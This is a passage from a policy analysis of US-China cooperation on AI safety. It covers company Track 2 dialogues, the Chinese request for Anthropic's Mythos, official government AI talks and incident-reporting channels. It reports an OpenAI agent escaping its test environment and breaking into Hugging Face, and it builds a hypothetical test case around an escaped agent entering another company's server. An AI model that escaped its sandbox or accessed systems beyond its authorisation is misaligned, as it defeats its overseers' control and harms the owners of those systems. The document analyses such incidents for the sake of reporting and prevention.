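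Retellings of the Times report differ in tone. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* describes the representative cornering the Anthropic officials and pushing for access. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, from Ukraine, places the request on the margins of the meeting and calls it unusual, but notes that it was not formally a request from the Chinese government. In Taiwan, Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026) presents it as an appeal to Anthropic to change its restrictive policy. The difference matters because it is normal to argue at an unofficial meeting that a policy is unfair, but not to ask a company to hand over a restricted product.

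Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the request. Some in the administration took it as evidence that Beijing would use any channel to obtain the most advanced American models. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. They may be right, since Chinese think tanks often coordinate with the government on sensitive subjects, but the officials were anonymous and the reports give no evidence to settle the question. The Liberty Times account does not name the think tank or quote a reply from it or Carnegie.

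In June the White House restricted Mythos to US citizens, partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already used it, according to a single source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). That report doesn't connect the group to the Singapore meeting. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times) reports that by August, officials in Beijing were asking why Anthropic denied China the use of its systems for normal purposes. They feared that someone could use such models as a weapon against China. So the representative had raised something Chinese officials cared about, whether or not Beijing approved the request in April.

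The convenor of a company dialogue could reduce the risk of a similar dispute with a few rules:

1. Participants do not ask one another for products, model access, data or changes to a company's sales policy. This applies at dinner and in the corridor as well as in the sessions.
2. Anyone with such a request gives it to the convenor in writing, and the convenor sends it to the company's lawyers after the meeting.
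3. A participant who receives a request in person declines to discuss it and tells the convenor the same day.
4. The convenor reports any breach to both governments in the same words, and does not invite the person again if it was deliberate.

The rule on corridor conversations is the most important of these, because people at unofficial meetings tend to raise delicate matters outside the sessions. The report to both governments would address the cause of the trouble, which was that American officials had to work out for themselves what the request meant, even though Anthropic's refusal had protected the model. A prompt, neutral account from the convenor might have made the request look less like part of a covert campaign.

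Under these rules, a participant with instructions from Beijing to ask could still have done so, but would have known in advance that the answer would be no and that the US government would be told, which is a reasonable deterrent. But the rules could discourage useful conversation if the convenor applied them too broadly. A Chinese expert should be free to say that keeping a powerful hacking model from Chinese defenders leaves Chinese hospitals exposed, and to ask what American companies propose to do about it.

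One decent answer to that question does not involve access. Anthropic could run its model on open-source software that companies in both countries depend on, and send the flaws it finds to the people who maintain that software. Chinese users would get the repairs without getting the model. Kimmel's research offers some support for this. He asked seven former American officials with experience of US-China dialogues, and six people involved in AI safety or Track 2 work, to rate 12 possible subjects for government talks. The former officials gave only two subjects, nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software, a better than even chance of a productive dialogue.

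### Advantages and weaknesses

A convenor can start a dialogue in a few months. It needs no charter, board vote or legal recognition, and a company can attend once to see whether the meeting is useful. The separation from the FMF is a considerable advantage for the American companies. Anthropic would not want Alibaba to have access to the FMF's private channel while the two companies are in dispute over distillation, but it could still spend two days discussing incident forms with an Alibaba engineer.

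Deniability also helps, because an engineer can say that a safeguard failed, or suggest that companies warn one another about escaped agents, without committing their employer to anything. If the idea is bad, nobody has to withdraw it in public. Such contacts also seem fairly resilient. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy broke down. Tsinghua CISS writes that Track 2 dialogues have continued quietly despite growing tensions. CISS runs one of these dialogues, so it is not neutral, but the continued meetings support its claim.

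Participants in a separate dialogue may be unable to act on what they agree. A head of model testing may want her company to share a test, but the legal department, the chief executive or a ministry may disagree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in government, where support from national leaders creates "a channel rather than a process" unless some agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further steps. Companies at least employ people who can evaluate models. Giving participants written authority over narrow matters would help, but it would not let an engineer promise to delay a release.

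Participants may also overestimate what they can achieve. In Kimmel's survey, the group with AI safety and Track 2 experience was more optimistic than the former officials about almost every subject. The survey had only 13 respondents, drawn mostly from his own contacts, so this result is only suggestive. The optimists may also know more about the technology. But people who enjoy a dialogue and find their counterparts reasonable can easily forget that those counterparts do not decide policy.

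Outsiders can seldom tell whether a confidential dialogue is working. A convenor that needs next year's grant has a reason to describe every meeting as productive, and the participants cannot contradict it without breaking confidentiality. The convenor could publish a few figures each year that reveal nothing confidential, such as how many companies had adopted the incident form and how many emergency contacts had answered a test call within an hour. If both numbers stayed at zero for two years, the funders should probably stop funding the dialogue and support other work.

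A small budget makes a dialogue easy to start but fragile. One foundation could pay for two meetings a year, and could end them by changing its priorities. Much of the dialogue's value also depends on personal trust, which is lost when the convenor's director retires or a safety engineer moves to another company. Chinese participants may distrust money from an American donor with strong views on slowing AI, and Americans would distrust money from a Chinese state fund. Two or three publicly named funders from different countries would be safer than one. The companies could also pay a small fee, which would show whether they valued the meetings.

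Governments can stop a dialogue without banning it. Chinese officials can refuse an engineer permission to travel, and an American company that sells to the US government may decide that attending looks bad. The Business Times reported in August that Beijing was considering sanctioning American AI developers, or adding them to a restricted-entity list, if Washington moved against Chinese companies. Sanctions would make it very hard for engineers from a Chinese company to meet with those developers.

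These limits affect what the companies should discuss. A July commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended that the two countries share emerging threats and methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, and suggested leaving only the less sensitive areas to Track 2. It described sharing approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control as particularly valuable. Companies could discuss how to design and score such tests without sharing the biological details or their elicitation techniques.

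They could also start with an incident that is already public. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tsinghua CISS cites reports that an open-source model from Zhipu helped to bring the agent under control. American and Chinese engineers could go through the published facts hour by hour and ask whom each company would have called. Nobody would have to reveal a new weakness. The American side would be explaining an embarrassing failure, which might make it easier for Chinese participants to discuss their own.

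### The test case

Suppose the Chinese developer whose agent escaped and the American company whose server it entered have both sent people to the dialogue. The developer's security engineer has her American counterpart's phone number. If her managers allow it, she can call within minutes and say that the agent was her company's and has stopped. Neither the FMF nor the AIIA has to approve or forward the message, so this could be the fastest notice possible without shared membership.

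Her managers may not allow her to call. The dialogue does not oblige the company to report anything, and her invitation gives her no right to speak for the company in a crisis. She might call anyway, at some risk to her job, or say nothing until officials had decided. It would help if each company, before joining, authorised its contact to send one fixed message without further approval. The message would give the time and the affected address, and state that the activity has stopped.

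The American engineer would have more reason to believe the caller than a stranger who wrote to a public security address, because he knows her voice and has perhaps spent several days with her. But she can only tell him what she knows, and her company might have told her it was an accident even if someone else in China had deliberately directed the agent. He would want to compare a few log entries with his own records and then have someone examine the rest.

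The convenor could arrange that examination more credibly than the AIIA could. The convenor could keep a short list of technical experts from third countries whom both sides had accepted in advance. Two of them would read the logs in confidence and report only whether the logs were consistent with an accident. Chinese data rules might prevent the developer from sending the logs abroad. The experts would then have to travel to China, and their answer might take a week or two. The logs could also be incomplete or altered. Still, an outside opinion would be worth having before the American company decided what to tell the public.

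The dialogue would help much less with distributing the fix. A convenor with five employees has no secure system for sending technical details to dozens of developers, and the Chinese rule on unpublished flaws would still apply. Once a fix was public, the convenor could alert the other participants, but developers outside the dialogue would have to find out about it some other way.

If the American company had never sent anyone to the dialogue, the developer would contact the convenor, which would have to find the right person. That might take an hour on a weekday and two days over a weekend. A small think tank is unlikely to have anyone on duty overnight, so the participants should have one another's phone numbers and use the convenor as a backup.

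Even a good contact list may fail when relations are tense. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Company engineers have less reason than generals to refuse a call, but they may receive instructions not to answer. The convenor should hold unannounced drills several times a year. If a company's contact repeatedly fails to answer, the other companies will know not to rely on that contact in an emergency.

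## A company group attached to government talks

In the fifth arrangement, the American and Chinese governments hold official talks on AI and attach a group of company experts to them. The experts advise the delegations, draft technical procedures and help investigate incidents, while the officials decide what their governments will accept. Officials can end a private dialogue between companies by telling engineers not to attend, but they have less reason to do this to talks they run themselves. By autumn 2026 the two governments had started official talks, but they do not appear to have attached any companies to them.

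### The official record

The US and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the meeting a mismatch. They say the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

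Asia Society describes the American team differently, as generalists from the White House and the diplomatic service. It says the channel did not survive the change of American administration mainly because the institutions behind it had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since the Americans probably knew more about the technology than the Chinese diplomats did, but testing models was not the job of the team's leaders. The only concrete understanding from that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

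At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try government talks on AI again. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, but the American government had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis in June.

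Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session four months later, during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two men lead the AI dialogue because they already lead the trade talks. The Chinese state news agency's report on the first day, carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives AI one sentence after the trade news. Officials did discuss sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

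The leaders endorsed the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are nearly identical. Both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, schedule another exchange for November, and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text keeps "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording.

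Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump said that at least minimal safeguards were a good thing, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

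Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The understanding is a useful signal, but it lacks the detail engineers would need to write a procedure.

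It is unclear whether He and Bessent held the further session due by the end of November. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The September texts give companies no role, and neither government appears to have announced one since.

The incident channel also lacks important details. Before Shenzhen, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Bessent said in November that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best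 practices for testing advanced models before release. Developers do most of that testing, so officials will find it hard to do this without them.

### What companies could supply

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". Few people in either government have both the expertise to test models and the authority to make decisions.

On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI safety institute, has the most expertise in evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let it examine advanced models. But these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has much more power, but its role in intelligence makes it an awkward participant in early talks with China. Bessent has the president's confidence, but the Treasury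 has little experience with AI and he has only a small staff working on it.

Authority in China is just as scattered. The Cyberspace Administration clears new AI services for public release, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the security ministries deal with hacking. None of them both specialises in frontier risks and has authority over the others. He Lifeng oversees finance, commerce and trade, so he would need several bodies that do not report to him to cooperate. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) seems to have good relations with the leading laboratories, but Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese government testers work as closely with developers as CAISI's do.

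Company staff could fill some of this gap. They know how their tests work and how much a result can change when someone improves the prompts. They have the logs of any incident and usually write the fix. They can also tell officials when a proposed rule would not work.

Suppose the two governments agreed to notify each other whenever an AI agent "exceeds its authorisation". An engineer might point out that test agents often try to open files they are not allowed to read, and that a large developer could record thousands of such attempts in a week. The channel would fill with trivial notices and the duty officers would stop reading them. The engineer could suggest a narrower trigger, such as an agent gaining access to someone else's computer. Officials would still have to decide whether access to one computer was enough to require a notice.

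American nuclear officials already work with a developer in roughly this way. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, working in a top-secret environment. The government and the company then built classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Chinese companies could not take part in the classified testing, but the project shows that weapons experts and model developers can produce a safeguard that neither could easily build alone.

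Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be an easier subject for early technical exchange than hacking. Neither government wants terrorists to get them, whereas talks about hacking soon turn to Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the dispute over distillation. This is plausible, but it is a problem for the incident channel, because an escaped agent will usually look like a hacker.

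Each government should pair the company experts with testers of its own. A developer has an interest in describing its own failures as minor and its competitors' as alarming, and an official without technical staff cannot easily tell whether those descriptions are accurate. The United States could use CAISI for this. China would have to choose one of CnAISDA's members, preferably one that does not build competing models.

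### The proposed Risk and Incident Dialogue

A proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gives companies a defined place. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing mechanism with four functions:

1. Developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own AI governance.
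3. Establishing procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. Consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

The September agreement covers parts of the second and third functions. The first is still missing, and the third depends on it, because a duty officer cannot apply a notification procedure without knowing what counts as an incident. The fourth would probably be the most valuable to companies, because a review held months later, when nobody is trying to assign blame, could show why a notice arrived late or why the recipient did not believe it.

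Each side would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group that runs the dialogue, much as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual cabinet-level talks under President Obama. Subgroups under it would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and civilian matters. Godek and Elmgren propose introducing the structure in phases and adapting existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

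Industry representatives would thus sit in the subgroups. This seems right, because an engineer can help decide what an incident form should contain but should not decide whether a government warns its rival. The arrangement also protects the company, because an official will have approved any notice that later proves embarrassing.

The model for the proposal is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in 1998. Under it, officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air, including dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Other agreements set the rules of conduct. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical or strategic.

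The maritime agreement's record is less comforting than that conclusion suggests. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Military officers therefore lost a forum for discussing accidents when an accident was more likely. But the meetings resumed in the same format, whereas the Geneva channel on AI lapsed. Restarting a standing mechanism with a name, a schedule and known participants is probably easier than repeating a single meeting.

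The proposal leaves open who would choose the industry representatives. Presumably each government would choose its own. One clear advantage is that Beijing could send Alibaba or Zhipu without the consent of the American companies that accuse them of distillation, and those American companies could meet them because the US government had asked them to.

But governments may also choose companies for political reasons. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Asia Society. Officials who rejected a former Anthropic researcher might well exclude the company's current researchers, however useful they would be. China could prefer companies with close ties to the state. Each government could reduce this risk by inviting every developer whose models pass a published capability threshold.

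### The Security Council briefing

American and Chinese developers have already been invited to the same official meeting. On 23 September 2026, while Xi was in the United States, France chaired a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI and international security. A preview in Global Times cited a Reuters report that representatives of DeepSeek and Moonshot would brief the council, and a CNBC report that named OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue.

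Altman and Amodei spoke at the briefing, which the Associated Press covered in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). It is unclear from the advance reports whether the two Chinese companies spoke, or what they would have said. Their invitation is still notable because three American agencies had publicly accused both companies of distillation 15 days earlier. The venue also suits Beijing. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

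A public briefing can put a company's warning on record in front of many governments, including those that have no frontier developers. If a chief executive tells the council that his company will report escaped agents, journalists can later ask whether it did. A briefing also lets a Chinese company appear beside American ones without joining their organisation.

A council briefing is a poor place to exchange anything sensitive. Speakers prepare their remarks in advance, lawyers review them, and nobody demonstrates a working jailbreak to ambassadors. The briefers address the council and do not negotiate with one another, and no one has to follow up afterwards. For example, OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the heads of both companies were due at the same briefing two months later. They could usefully tell governments what had gone wrong, but Hugging Face had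 needed the logs and an explanation in July.

### The dispute over aims

Experts disagree about whether official talks should restrict what developers build. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control, but he thinks the governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking, biological risks and model theft.

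MacCarthy and Schonander, who write for the Brookings Institution, think both ask too much. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share how they test for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

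Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of decisions to use them. Similarly, an American and a Chinese company might each decide to test its agents on isolated networks and describe how it does so, without making its testing conditional on the other's.

This is the better aim for a company group in the near term. Company engineers cannot negotiate for a state, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their models would raise serious questions under competition law. Companies can also start exchanging test methods before anyone has solved verification. But the reply does not fully answer McGuire's position. If developers are cutting corners because they fear falling behind, learning a competitor's best practices will not remove that fear, and only a limit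 that binds both sides could.

There is more agreement that chip exports should not be traded for safety measures. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such bargain, for example one that gave China more powerful chips in return for restrictions on Chinese open-source models. McGuire wants tighter export controls but would keep them out of the safety talks, and he does not think that tightening them would rule out cooperation. A trade would give China a reason to withhold a safety measure until Washington loosened its chip controls. It would also discourage American officials from supporting the measure, because they would appear to favour looser export controls.

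MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude two other subjects from the talks. One is Chinese access to restricted American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The other is pressure on China to stop publishing weights, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its industry, and which would be inconsistent with Washington's encouragement of open models. They think the talks should cover how to make open models safer, since nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop users from removing the safeguards. A company group could work on this. Meta and Alibaba would be among the obvious participants, because both have published models and neither would have to reveal the weights of a closed one.

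Later events partly match what the paper proposed. The incident channel resembles its suggested commitment to make contact outside the regular meetings when something urgent happens. But the governments placed the AI dialogue inside the trade talks, where the same two officials discuss tariffs and investment. That makes it harder to keep chips and safety apart, even if the agenda separates them.

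### Authority, delay and politics

The main advantage of official talks is that governments can remove obstacles that companies cannot. China's industry ministry could decide in advance which details of a software flaw a developer may send abroad in an emergency. The US Commerce Department could license a defined set of exchanges with Zhipu. The presence of officials would make a safety discussion look less like a cartel, although it would not by itself protect companies from private lawsuits. Governments can also order a reluctant developer to report an incident.

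In return, companies would have to accept the pace of diplomacy. In the four months between the Beijing agreement and the first session, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. In November, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the governments were setting up. A company group would not have to wait for every summit, but it would need approval from officials in both capitals before using a new incident form.

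Politics could do more damage than delay. Asia Society finds that people in Beijing already suspect the leading American developers of becoming part of the national security state, and Anthropic's engineers would reinforce that suspicion if they joined an American delegation. Chinese engineers would face the same suspicion in Washington. People who might have spoken frankly at a private meeting would keep to their government's position, especially if an official were taking notes. Some companies would also be tempted to lobby. Alibaba, for example, wants to get off American risk lists, and the head of its delegation would be meeting people who could help with that.

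The talks have so far continued despite some friction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still discussed AI three days later. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the talks can withstand disputes, because both presidents wanted a successful summit and the dispute was new. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could too, since the same officials run both.

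American politics is another source of instability. Senior officials change with each administration, and the Geneva channel disappeared after one such change. Trump supports minimal safeguards but said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Company engineers may stay in their jobs longer than the officials they advise. The governments could therefore agree at the start that the company group may continue its technical work, perhaps under a private convenor, if they suspend their own meetings. Officials might refuse, because suspending a dialogue is a way to show displeasure, and the signal is weaker if half the participants keep meeting.

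### The test case

In the test case, a Chinese developer's escaped agent has broken into an American company's server. Suppose first that the governments have their incident channel but there is no company group. The developer tells its regulator, which decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. A Chinese official then contacts an American one, whose staff work out which agency should call the American company. This might take several hours if everyone is at work and knows the procedure. It could take days over a weekend, or if Chinese officials want to investigate first. The officials might also decide that a break-in at one server does not count as an incident, since the published texts do not define "incident".

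With a company group, engineers would already have written the form and officials would have approved it. The developer could send the notice directly to the American company and both governments at the same time. The American company would receive it within an hour or two, with a few log entries to compare with its own records.

The Chinese government could also state in the notice that it did not order the intrusion, an assurance that none of the other arrangements can offer. The American company might reasonably doubt the statement, but a lie would endanger a channel that Beijing will want when an American agent breaks into a Chinese system. American intelligence agencies could also help the company judge the claim by comparing the intrusion with the methods of known Chinese groups.

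Official talks would be particularly useful for distributing the fix. The Chinese industry ministry could approve its release or press the software's maker to publish it. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, could then alert companies across the country, including those outside the FMF. Later, engineers and officials from both sides could review the incident together and change the form if it had left an obvious question unanswered.

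The main drawback is that an official notice gives a small accident political importance. Once the Treasury secretary's staff know, members of Congress may hear of it, and a trade negotiator may use it in negotiations. The developer could expect trouble at home for embarrassing its government, so it might report nothing, even though it would have been willing to call the victim privately.

The governments could avoid some of this by reserving their channel for serious cases and letting companies handle the rest directly. An intrusion into one company's server would usually not be serious enough. If the agent had reached the control system of an American power station, American officials would need to hear from Beijing immediately, because they might already be deciding how to respond to an attack. If the governments had suspended their talks a month earlier over chips or Taiwan, the engineers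 would still have one another's phone numbers, but the Chinese developer would probably not let its staff call without permission.
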